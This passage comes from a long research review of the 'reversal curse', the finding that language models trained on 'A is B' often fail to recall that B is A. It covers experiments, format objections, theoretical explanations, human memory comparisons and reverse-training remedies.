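| 2 trillion tokens, normal order | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| The same 1 trillion tokens, normal and reversed | 3.8% | 10.4% |

The models with ordinary training could rarely answer in either direction, so the lack of a real gap between the directions doesn't count as a failure to replicate the reversal curse. The last row is more informative. The parents were just as obscure and the underlying documents were the same as in the first row, yet the score for naming the celebrity more than tripled, so obscurity can't explain the difference. The scores are low, though, and come from one small model per condition, so they don't show how much of GPT-4's gap was due to order.

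*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also uses parent–child pairs, but it fine-tunes models on them in one direction and tests them in the other. This measures what models generalize from fine-tuning rather than what they learned about celebrities in pretraining.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on facts from Wikipedia

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on recent models. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A forward question asks for the name that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. Each question had two wordings, and the models answered each wording eight times. The researchers used web searches to discard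 questions with more than one good answer, which avoids the sibling problem.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse, so the weak form still held for most models on natural facts. But GPT-5's gap of 9 points is much smaller than the 46-point gap between GPT-4's two headline scores in 2023.

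These scores cover only facts that a model had already shown it had stored, either by completing the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the later name, or by answering a forward question placed after that passage. This selection again favours the forward direction and may explain part of the 9-point gap. The bias is less severe than in the celebrity experiment, because the models then had to answer without the passage and could fail.

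The much smaller gap doesn't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts, because Wikipedia facts differ in kind from facts about celebrities' parents, and other web pages may state many of them in the opposite order. Obscurity also had a large effect in the same study. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most visited fifth of the pages, but only 63.3% from the least visited fifth. This makes it more plausible that the parents' obscurity accounted for a good part of the original gap.

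When the researchers offered four possible answers instead, the disadvantage disappeared. Reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have a two-way association but struggle to recall it. A simpler possibility is that models pass the multiple-choice test without a reverse link. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can start from that name and recall where the band first played, which is the forward direction.

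Letting the models reason before answering had a similar effect, and cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think that this reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. They found that it helped reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. However, the same pattern would appear if a model thought of several bands and checked each one in the forward direction, because it would also need to have stored the fact. GPT-4 used a similar method when it listed celebrities and their mothers. Whichever explanation is right, users of a reasoning model may rarely notice the reversal failure.

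### How a famous example stops being a test

Asking a current model who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is probably no longer tests reversal. The question was interesting in 2023 because the web had a lot of text about Tom Cruise's mother but very little that began with her name. Thousands of people then read about models failing it, and every explanation of the failure had to state the reversed fact. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still prints this question and its reverse, along with GPT-4's failed answer. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, part of an online course, warns that models with training data from after September 2023 probably know the answer for this reason. The course gives no measurements, but a model trained on "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" has learned the fact in the same direction as the question, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can reverse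 facts.

A commenter on the 2023 announcement had predicted this, arguing that nobody had cared about Tom Cruise's mother in her own right, and that if people started to care, the reversed fact would show up in the training data. The other 1,572 pairs are less likely to have been reversed in training data this way because few people discuss them individually, but the dataset has been public since the paper came out. A new test on natural facts would need pairs that nobody has published as examples of the reversal curse, and preferably a model whose training text can be searched for each fact in both orders.

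## Is the failure an artifact of the training format or the question format?

The training format does not explain the reversal failure. Researchers found the same failure with invented names after training models on every word of each sentence, the change the best-known critic had asked for. The question format matters more. Models that can't produce a name from a description can often pick it from a list, and they rarely fail when the prompt contains the fact itself. But a list lets a model start from the name, as it did in training, so a correct choice doesn't show that the model can recall the fact in reverse. These results narrow the reversal curse to a claim about producing an answer from the weights alone.

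### Splitting a sentence into prompt and completion

The best-known objection to the training format came in November 2023 from Andrew Mayne, a novelist who had worked at OpenAI. In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (Mayne, 2023), he blamed the way Berglund and colleagues had formatted their training data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service took each example as a "prompt" and a "completion", and Berglund and colleagues had split their sentences between the two. For example, they put "Daphne Barrington was" in the prompt and the description of her as a film director in the completion. Mayne left the prompt empty and put the whole sentence in the completion. He also tried the message format that ChatGPT-style models use. Using an invented fact about a book by Tom Cruise, he reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo could name Cruise when given the book.

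The split could matter because of what it does to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one example, the loss is

$$L = -w\sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; - \sum_{t \in \text{completion}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is a token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $w$ is the prompt's weight in the loss. If $w$ is 0, which experimenters call masking the prompt, the model reads Daphne Barrington's name but is not trained to predict it. If $w$ is 1, every token counts equally, and the loss is the same as in ordinary next-token training on the unsplit sentence.

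Masking could plausibly cause a spurious failure, because a model that has never had to produce the words "Daphne Barrington" might be unable to do so even if it had connected her with the film. But removing the mask only trains the model to predict "Daphne" at the start of a text and "Barrington" after "Daphne". It doesn't train the model to predict her name from the description, because the description comes later in the sentence. The direct effect is to make her name more likely in general.

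The authors had not masked the prompt. An appendix to *The Reversal Curse* states this for the search over training settings and for the larger dataset. One of the authors repeated it in reply to Mayne's post and added that they might have emphasized it more. This removes most of the objection, because the position of the split between prompt and completion should make little difference when the prompt is unmasked ($w = 1$).

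OpenAI ran the fine-tuning for the GPT-3 experiments on its own servers, so outsiders had to trust that it trained on the text as they expected, and OpenAI could change the service without telling them. The Llama-7b experiments avoid this problem because the researchers ran the training themselves, and reverse accuracy was near zero there too.

### Would the model have said "Tom Cruise" anyway?

If the split made little difference, Mayne's success needs another explanation. Mayne had trained on a single name, and the authors suggested in the same reply that this might have made "Tom Cruise" a likelier answer to all sorts of questions without linking him to the invented book.

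A hypothetical calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a trained name by 1,000, whatever the question. Tom Cruise is famous, so the model might start by giving him odds of 1 to 1,000 as the author of an unfamiliar book. Training makes those odds even, so the model names him about half the time. An invented person such as Uriah Hawthorne might start at 1 to 1,000,000. The same boost raises his odds to only 1 to 1,000, so the model almost never names him. The model hasn't linked either person to a book, but the experiment appears to succeed for Cruise and fail for Hawthorne.

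Mayne's method reportedly worked for Tom Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne. Mayne's explanation doesn't easily account for this, because if the split had caused the failure, removing it should have helped with both names.

The control that would decide the matter is to ask the same model about books that have nothing to do with Cruise. Let $n$ be his name, $d$ the description of the book in the training data, and $d'$ a description of some other invented book. The quantity to measure is

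$$\Delta = \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(n \mid d)}{P_{\text{before}}(n \mid d)} - \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(n \mid d')}{P_{\text{before}}(n \mid d')}$$

The first term is how much training raised the probability of "Tom Cruise" for the right book, and the second is the same increase for the wrong book. If $\Delta$ is about zero, training has made his name more likely regardless of the book. If $\Delta$ is clearly positive across several wrong books, training has created a link in the reverse direction.

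Training on more names would be better still. An experimenter could train a model on text that attributes one invented book to each of 20 famous people, then ask it who wrote each book. A model that had only become more likely to output those 20 names would name the right author about once in 20 tries.

Berglund and colleagues already made this kind of comparison for Daphne Barrington in their prompt-tuning experiment, and found no sign of a link. But she is an invented person, so the result doesn't show what happens with famous people. They might differ because Wang and Sun found that transformers could reverse facts when a single unique symbol stood for each name, and a model may treat a very familiar name more like a single symbol than it does a newly introduced name. This is speculation, and one success with one name is very weak evidence for it.

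### The same training data without the split

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained on the original celebrity sentences, which contain many invented names, but computed the loss over the entire document. They presented this as a departure from the original method, so the misunderstanding about masking had persisted after the original authors' reply.

The study fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families, and averaged each result over three training runs. The training data were the name-first and description-first groups of the original dataset, with 30 celebrities in each.

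When the models had learned a fact with the name first and had to supply the name, they scored between 0.3% and 3.9%. These scores measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the response. A response with only the right first name would get partial credit, so the share of fully correct answers was probably lower. Mayne's proposed change therefore did not fix the failure when the names were invented.

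### Picking the name from four options

Lin and colleagues also asked about the same facts in four-option multiple-choice questions. The wrong options came from the same group of 30 celebrities as the right one, so a model couldn't rule them out by noticing that it had learned them in a different order. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Free answers are scored by word overlap, and multiple-choice answers by percentage correct, where chance is 25%.

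| Order in training | What the model had to supply | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (forward) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name (forward) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The second row seems to refute the reversal curse, since models that almost never produced the right name chose it from four options about 70% of the time. The third row is stranger. The models had learned these facts with the description first and could nearly always supply the name when they answered freely, but they did little better than guessing when the right name was among the options.

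Two models with 70 billion weights showed the same pattern. They chose the right name about 66% of the time for name-first facts and 27% for description-first facts. Fine-tuning did little damage to the models' general abilities, since scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed by no more than about two percentage points in the models the researchers checked.

To explain the third row, Lin and colleagues proposed that models have a "thinking bias" towards names. When a question and its options contain both names and descriptions, a model starts from the names and retrieves facts about them. This works for Daphne Barrington, because the model learned to go from her name to her film, but it fails for Uriah Hawthorne, because the model learned to go from his symphony to his name.

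For evidence, they asked four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The fact began with a name in 70.5% to 100% of the responses, depending on the model and the type of question. They then gave questions about 149 real celebrities to the original chat models, which had not been fine-tuned on invented facts, and 90.9% to 99.8% of those responses began with a name. This is suggestive, but English sentences about people usually begin with the person, so the models may have been following that convention rather than showing how they found the answer.

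A second test used a saliency score, which combines how much attention the model pays to a token with how much a change in that attention would affect the loss. In the middle and later layers of two Llama-2 models, names had a larger effect on the answer than descriptions did, even when the descriptions were closer to the answer. But the score is an average over the tokens in each name or description, and a description has more words, many of them uninformative, which could lower its average.

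Lin and colleagues found a similar bias towards titles when they used invented novels and their plots instead of people. In multiple-choice tests, the models could use only the facts that they had learned with the book's title first.

### How a list allows a forward lookup

The item about Daphne Barrington, an invented celebrity, shows how a model could choose correctly without a reverse link. The fine-tuned Llama-2 13B had learned that she directed "A Journey Through Time" from text that put her name first. It answered Cora Bellingham, another invented celebrity, when asked who directed the work without any options. When the options were Daphne Barrington, Mallory Blackwood, Fallon Huxley and Cora Bellingham, it chose Barrington. Seeing her name could have let it recall the fact in the order it had learned.

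With Barrington's name in the prompt, the model could start from the name. It could recall that Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", that Bellingham was known for something else, and so on, and then choose the name whose description matched the question. Each recall goes from name to description, the direction the model had learned, so a correct answer doesn't show that it had also stored the link from the film to its director.

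Probability theory gives the same answer. If the four options are $n_1$ to $n_4$ and the description is $d$, Bayes' rule says

$$P(n_i \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid n_i)\,P(n_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(d \mid n_j)\,P(n_j)}$$

The left side is the reverse question, but the right side needs only forward probabilities and a prior probability for each name. Suppose the four names have equal prior probabilities. If the model gives the description a probability of 0.5 after "Daphne Barrington" and 0.001 after each of the others, the right name gets a probability of 0.5 / 0.503, or over 99%. Without a list, the model would have to make the same comparison across every name it might produce.

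Facts trained with the description before the name can distinguish the two explanations. If training in one order creates a link in both directions, and a list of options merely brings it out, a list should help with these facts too. If models instead look up each listed name in the forward direction, a list should not help, because going from name to description reverses the training order. In one case, the same model answered "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies" without options, but chose Leona Hargrove when the options were Hawthorne, Hargrove, Preston Windgate and Nathaniel Crestwood. Across all six models, multiple-choice scores for such facts were close to chance, as the forward-lookup explanation predicts.

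When the prompt asked for a written fact first, the four models' accuracy in choosing the name on name-first facts fell from 65–72% to 33–60%, possibly because the prompt asked for only one fact, so a model had to pick one name before comparing them all. On the "Abyssal Melodies" question, for example, the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, had composed the work, and then chose him. It seems to have copied the description from the question and attached it to the wrong name. A better test of forward lookup would ask the model to write facts about each option before choosing.

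Lin and colleagues considered a simpler objection, that a model might choose a name just because it had often appeared alongside the description in training. They pointed out that names and descriptions had appeared together just as often in the description-first facts, and the models still could not match them. This is a good reply to the co-occurrence objection, but it doesn't rule out a forward lookup.

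Their explanation of the third row of the table therefore weakens their interpretation of the second. They present the success with name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models can't understand that A and B are the same. It is a counterexample if understanding means being able to tell that a name and a description belong together. But the strong form of the reversal curse concerns the probability of the name when the model is given only the description, and a test that supplies the name can't measure that.

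Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the failures either. The researchers trained models on such questions about other invented celebrities, with the answers included. The models improved on questions about those celebrities but stayed close to chance on the original description-first group.

### Four candidates that the model cannot see

The explanation also predicts that four candidates help only if they appear in the model's prompt. Lampinen and colleagues' rerun of the celebrity experiment tested this, because the four names they compared were never in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt. The model therefore could not start from "Daphne Barrington" and work forwards, and it scored near zero after fine-tuning.

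This is a useful contrast with the 65–78% that Lin and colleagues found with visible options, but the studies used different models and training data. Gemini's bias towards names it had been trained to predict also exaggerates the contrast. A cleaner experiment would use one model and draw all four names from the name-first group, showing the options in one condition and hiding them in the other.

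The same caution applies to the multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues on Wikipedia facts, since their models could see the options too.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Reversal is much easier when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this with four sizes of GPT-3. Each prompt contained three worked examples of the task, followed by a statement about one of the invented celebrities and a question asking for the information in the opposite order. The three larger models answered every question correctly, whether it asked for a name or a description. The smallest, with 350 million weights, scored 100% on one type of question and 96.67% (29 out of 30) on the other.

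As with GPT-4, this shows that the failure after fine-tuning did not come from misunderstanding the word "is". But the test is very easy, because the answer is always the other half of the statement just before the question, and the three examples show that pattern. A model could score 100% by copying, without finding the right fact among many.

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison harder and fairer by putting the entire celebrity dataset into Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt instead of one sentence, so the model had to find the relevant celebrity among all the others. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect on the reversals that it almost always got wrong after fine-tuning on the same data.

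This gap is the best evidence that the difficulty lies in using facts from the weights. The information was the same, so missing information can't explain the failure after fine-tuning. The model probably succeeds when the fact is in the prompt because it can look back at the text. When it reaches "A Journey Through Time" in the question, it can find the earlier mention of the film and read the name beside it, whether the name came before or after the title. After fine-tuning, it can't look back at the sentence and has only the changes that the sentence made to its weights.

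Having the facts in the prompt also helped in another experiment, but by less than with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues used 100 comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and repeated each one in ten short texts. The model had to prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to "glon are more dangerous than femp", so guessing would be right half the time.

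To test their suspicion that the nonsense words were to blame, the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Performance with the facts in the prompt fell considerably. Models therefore can't read facts perfectly from a long prompt whatever the material, and they seem to do better when the names resemble real ones.

Model size also mattered. In the test using the larger network of nonsense facts about animals and objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on reversals with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt on some parts of the test, such as drawing a conclusion from two statements.

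Learning from a prompt generalizes better than fine-tuning for reversals, but not for every task. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on artificial languages, where fixed rules determine which strings are allowed. Fine-tuning did better on new strings of the kind the models had learned from, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. That task involves learning rules rather than recalling facts about particular people, so these findings don't contradict the celebrity result.

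### Free recall as the remaining claim

The format arguments narrow the claim that models trained on "A is B" don't know that B is A. If recognizing that a name and a description match counts as knowing, models often do know it, provided they learned the fact with the name first. They usually can't produce the name from the description alone. This failure of free recall is still a failure to generalize, but it doesn't show that models fail to understand statements of identity.

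In practice, the failure matters most when a model has to answer from memory and the question gives no hint of the missing name. Lin and colleagues note that an external database can supply the kind of hint that their multiple-choice options did. A chatbot that searches the web may put the whole fact in its prompt, where models can usually reverse it.

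## Is it a failure of logic or an expected result of next-token training?

The evidence favours the view that the reversal curse is an expected result of next-token training, since a sentence gives a model practice at recalling a fact in only one direction. It is harder to explain why models that have seen so many facts in both orders don't learn to reverse new ones.

### From logical deduction to a missed pattern

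*The Reversal Curse* said in the first version of its abstract that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". A later version dropped the phrase and kept only the claim that models miss a common pattern in their training text.

One objection to calling it a failure of deduction is that English doesn't work like logic. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that people can rarely reverse a sentence without changing its meaning. For example, swapping the illnesses in "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" changes the point of the sentence. This is a good reason for a model not to reverse every sentence. But the objection doesn't apply to the failure in the celebrity experiment, because Berglund and colleagues meant each description to fit only one person.

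Zhu, Liu and colleagues, who ran the family-relationship experiment, also found evidence against the deduction reading. When the question reversed the order of the names, models did about equally badly on symmetric relations such as marriage and on pairs such as father and son. If models had trouble with the logic, they should have done better on symmetric relations, which are the same in both directions. The researchers concluded that the problem was the order of the names, not the meaning of the relation.

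The meta-learning reading is a claim about statistics, so it doesn't depend on "is" being symmetric. Let $D$ be the distribution of the training text, and let $d = n$ stand for the sentence "description is name". Berglund and colleagues claim that if the sentence "$n$ is $d$" appears in the text, then

$$P_D(d = n) > P_D(d' = n')$$

where $n'$ and $d'$ are a name and a description from the same text, paired at random. Suppose a text describes 1,000 people, with one description each, and gives half of the name-first facts in the other order too. Once a learner has seen "$n$ is $d$", the chance that "$d$ is $n$" also appears is one in two. For a random pairing it is about one in 2,000. A learner that had picked up this pattern would strongly favour the right name.

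A reader of the 2023 announcement objected that if people state a fact many times in one order and never in the other, a sensible learner might conclude that they avoid the other order. That could make the reversed sentence less likely to appear, but when a question already starts with the description, the model only has to predict which name goes with it.

Berglund and colleagues also note that the two orders often appear in the same document. In their example, one sentence says that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, and the next begins "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A model learning to predict her name there can copy it from the previous sentence. This kind of text would therefore teach a model to reverse facts in its prompt, but not facts stored in its weights. That would explain why models do well only at the first, although the paper doesn't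 test this explanation.

### A lookup table with one entry per direction

In a reply to the paper, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, said the result was unsurprising. To complete "Tom Cruise's mother is", a network has to recognise one name among all possible inputs and connect it to one of all possible outputs. In Nanda's sketch, the network first copies the information that the previous word was "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". A neuron (a single unit of the network) then responds to that combination and makes the output "Mary" more likely, followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer".

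This works like a lookup table entry with Cruise as input and his mother as output. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son needs a different entry, with a neuron that responds to her name and makes "Tom" more likely. Nanda could not see a reasonable way for a network to implement the symmetry. Another reader, however, said they would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models.

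Some evidence supports the lookup-table account. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing a fact inside a model did not carry over to the reverse direction. Even models that pass reversal tests may store each direction as a separate entry. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little evidence of a single representation serving both directions in models that had learned to answer both ways through masked training.

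But Nanda's doubt that a network could implement the symmetry was probably too strong. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) found a suitable structure in models that had escaped the reversal curse, but not in those that hadn't. If vectors $a$ and $b$ represent two people and a matrix $M$ represents "husband", the model can score the pair as $a^\top M b$. This equals $b^\top M^\top a$, so the transpose of $M$ represents "wife". The researchers could infer inverse relations this way in the models that had escaped the curse.

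### What the training update depends on

Berglund and colleagues gave a brief explanation close to Nanda's. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B too, so that it contains information about A. But they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B. They added that this doesn't rule out a model learning to store facts symmetrically.

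Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, put the same idea in terms of probability. The probability of two things appearing together can be split up in two ways:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

A model that had learned the joint probability $P(A, B)$ could answer in either direction. Next-token training on text with A first teaches only $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$. The network computes $P(A \mid B)$ separately, and nothing forces the result to be consistent with the other two. Kitouni and colleagues conclude that the failure is inherent in next-token training and that larger models won't fix it.

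### Two couples in a one-layer model

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that the failure occurs in a very small transformer. The model has one layer, and each name is a single token. It sees a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and gives every possible answer $y$ a score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{y,\text{name}} + W_{y,\text{relation}}\right)$$

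$W$ is a table of weights that the model learns. Ma and colleagues assume that "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband", so its weights are those of "husband" with the signs flipped.

Suppose training teaches the model that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan, but never asks about anyone's wife. Many different tables would give the right answers. Earlier theoretical work shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size. For these two couples, the solution in the paper gives the following weights (multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions):

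| Possible answer | Alice in question | Carol in question | Bob in question | Dan in question | "Husband" in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To find Alice's husband, we add the columns for Alice and "husband". Bob gets 9 and everyone else gets −3, so the model answers correctly. To find Bob's wife, we subtract the "husband" column from Bob's column. Alice and Carol both get 2, and Bob and Dan both get −2. The scores show that the answer is one of the wives, but not which one.

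The zeros in the columns for Bob and Dan cause the tie. No training question mentions either man, so setting their columns to zero leaves every training answer unchanged, and it can't increase the nuclear norm. Ma and colleagues assume that only one table has the smallest norm, so that table must have zeros there. (They prove the result by a longer route.) Their Theorem 3.3 states it for any number of pairs:

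$$h_{[b,\,r_-],\,a} = 0 \quad \text{for every wrong answer } a$$

Here $b$ is the husband in the question, $r_-$ is the reverse relation "wife", and $h$ is the right wife's score minus the score of another wife, $a$. As training continues, all the weights grow in proportion. The model becomes almost certain of its forward answers but divides the probability equally among the wives in the reverse direction, which is the strong form of the reversal curse. With 100 couples, the right wife would get about 1%.

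The theorem is also evidence against the view that the reversal curse is a failure of deduction. The assumptions supply the logical rule that "wife" is the opposite of "husband", but the model still fails because it lacks the specific link from Bob to Alice.

Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ten pairs, and its weights matched the prediction. But the proof fixes the model's attention to each token and covers only training data in which no pair appears in both orders, so it can't show whether a model could learn to reverse facts from examples. It also doesn't show that the network is incapable of reversal, since they also prove that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" breaks the tie in favour of the right answer.

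Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, did include pairs in both orders. Ma and colleagues worked out where training ends up, whereas Zhu, Huang and colleagues had earlier tracked how the weights change during training. In their one-layer model, a sentence that starts with Alice changes only the weights used when Alice is in the question. The probability of a forward answer approaches 1, but the probability of a reverse answer never rises above $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They also trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. For those 60 pairs, it did no better than chance in the missing direction.

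Their paper gives a reason not to force symmetry on a model. A model trained with a method that treats both orders alike would also learn "tall is John" from "John is tall".

### One person represented in two ways

Wang and Sun found that transformers can learn to reverse facts from examples if each entity is a single unique symbol. Even their one-layer models succeeded, which limits how far the 2024 proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues applies. Wang and Sun used far more data, with at least 2,500 entities in facts stated in both directions. They also gave each entity one learnable vector, which the model used both to read the entity and to predict it. The proof treats the weights for the two directions as separate, so it doesn't cover models that connect them through a shared vector.

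Wang and Sun see the failure with ordinary names as a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience about how a brain combines scattered information into one concept. One of the two causes they propose is inconsistency in how a model represents the same person. When a model reads "Tom Smith", it represents him in its lower layers, but when it is about to output his name, the representation appears in its upper layers. Nothing makes the two representations match, so what the model learns about Smith as an answer may not be available when he is the subject of a question.

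The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the patterns of neuron activity that their names produce. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^\top \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

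where $L$ is the loss. The first term is the change that $a$ needs. The second is a change meant for $b$, and it grows as the activity patterns overlap, which they may do if two people have the same surname.

To test the inconsistency explanation, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict its own internal representation of the next entity instead of the words in the entity's name, which encourages it to represent an entity the same way in both roles. The model could then reverse many facts, where ordinary transformers had scored 0.0%. It did worse when more people shared each first name and surname, and deeper versions fell almost to zero when 20 people shared each one, which fits the entanglement explanation.

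They then added a memory layer that gives each name a separate entry, and performance improved a lot. Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, because the standard layers it replaced had nearly as many effective parameters (61.1 million compared with 61.4 million). Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle.

These experiments show that Wang and Sun's changes work in small models with artificial names. They are weaker evidence about why ordinary models fail, because predicting representations also changes the training objective. The results could therefore also fit Berglund and colleagues' explanation, if predicting B now also changes how the model represents B when reading it. Wang and Sun call their account a conjecture and say their design relied on knowing where in the network to find each concept.

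### Do people reverse what they learn?

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues give the alphabet and poems as examples, but say they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment. The alphabet is a poor comparison because it is a long sequence, and the reversal curse concerns pairs.

Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* reviewed decades of experiments and found that after recalling a word from a list, people are about twice as likely to continue with the next word as with the previous one. But when they study pairs of common words, they usually recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. When Kahana tested individual pairs in both directions, success in one direction predicted success in the other almost perfectly.

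One model in Kahana's paper has the same limitation as the one-layer transformer. It stores pairs of vectors $a_j$ and $b_j$ in a matrix:

$$W = \sum_j b_j a_j^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by $a_k$ gives $b_k$ plus some error from the other pairs, but multiplying it by $b_k$ does not give $a_k$. Backward recall also requires the terms $a_j b_j^\top$. People who memorize word pairs behave as if they had stored both sets of terms.

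The symmetry of human memory associations has exceptions. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that people's forward and backward associations can change separately when the two words are related in meaning. Matching experiments, in which people learn which picture goes with another, have also raised doubts. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, cite a review of 37 human studies, nearly all of which had flaws such as showing both items at once or using instructions that suggested both directions.

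Their own experiments removed the main flaws and still found symmetry. Participants made more mistakes on trials where reversing a learned pair would lead them to the wrong answer. However, they chose between two visible pictures, so they could have used the same forward lookup as a language model in a multiple-choice test. Kahana's recall experiments are a better comparison because people had to produce the missing word.

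Other animals often fail to reverse what they learn. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, brain scans showed a surprise response in people when a learned pairing was broken in either direction, but in monkeys only when it was broken in the learned direction. Pigeons usually fail too. One theory, which closely resembles Wang and Sun's account, is that a pigeon treats a picture as two different things depending on whether it is the question or a possible answer. In some experiments, training pigeons to match each picture to itself made them more likely to reverse a learned pairing.

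None of this shows that language models should reverse facts as people do. Someone who studies a pair of words may expect a test and can rehearse them in either order, which would amount to training on the reversed fact. Recall soon after study may also be more like a model reading a fact from its prompt than retrieving it from its weights.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together. The meta-learning reading describes what a good learner would do, while the lookup-table and gradient accounts explain how a model could fail to do it. They differ in their predictions about training on more facts in both orders. If models can learn the general pattern, enough of these examples should help them with facts they have seen in only one order. If each direction needs its own entry and training, examples about other people shouldn't help.

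Training on reverse questions about some people did not help Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer them about others. This supports the view that models store facts about ordinary names as separate entries, as in a lookup table. But examples do help when the facts use unique symbols, so the lookup-table account can't be a general law about transformers.

Only the binding account predicts that changing the names alone, with the same facts in the same order, should affect how well a model learns to reverse them. Wang and Sun's results with shared names support this in small models. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a large pretrained model on many facts in both orders, using unique one-token names in one condition and overlapping names in the other, then test it on facts it had seen in only one order.

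## If a change in training removes the failure, was it ever fundamental?

The reversal failure is not a fundamental limit of transformers. Researchers have removed much of it by changing only the training text or only what the model has to predict during training. But after next-token training on text that gives a fact in one order, models still usually can't reverse it if the people in it have ordinary names. Most of the successful changes give the model practice at producing the name from the description, so they are weak evidence that models can infer a reversed fact without such practice.

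A remedy is still useful evidence about the cause. If the architecture (the design of the network) were the whole cause, the same network would fail however it was trained. If the next-token objective were the whole cause, changing the text would help only if the new text supplied the reversed facts. If the text were the whole cause, a new objective on the same text would make no difference.

### Adding a reversed copy of the text

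Reverse training, which helped a small model name celebrities when given their parents, keeps the ordinary architecture and next-token objective and only adds a reversed copy of the text. Golovneva and colleagues tried several ways of reversing it. One reverses the order of the words, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another keeps names intact, and a third cuts the text into pieces of random length and reverses the order of the pieces.

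One test used pairs of invented entities with names made up of code words. The training text gave every pair in the forward direction and half of them also in reverse, and the model had to give the other half in reverse. The table shows accuracy by name length.

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus a copy with every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
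| Plus a reversed copy with names intact | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Ordinary training failed completely, although the model had seen half of the pairs in both orders. Reversing every word helped mainly with short names, possibly because the model had learned the names backwards and couldn't reverse longer ones.

The method also worked on the fictitious celebrities. For facts Llama-2 7B had learned with the name first, its accuracy at supplying the name rose from 0.0% to 89.7% with names kept intact and to 99.0% with random pieces. For facts learned with the description first, its accuracy at supplying the description rose from 4.0% to only 6.0% with names intact, but to 70.0% with random pieces.

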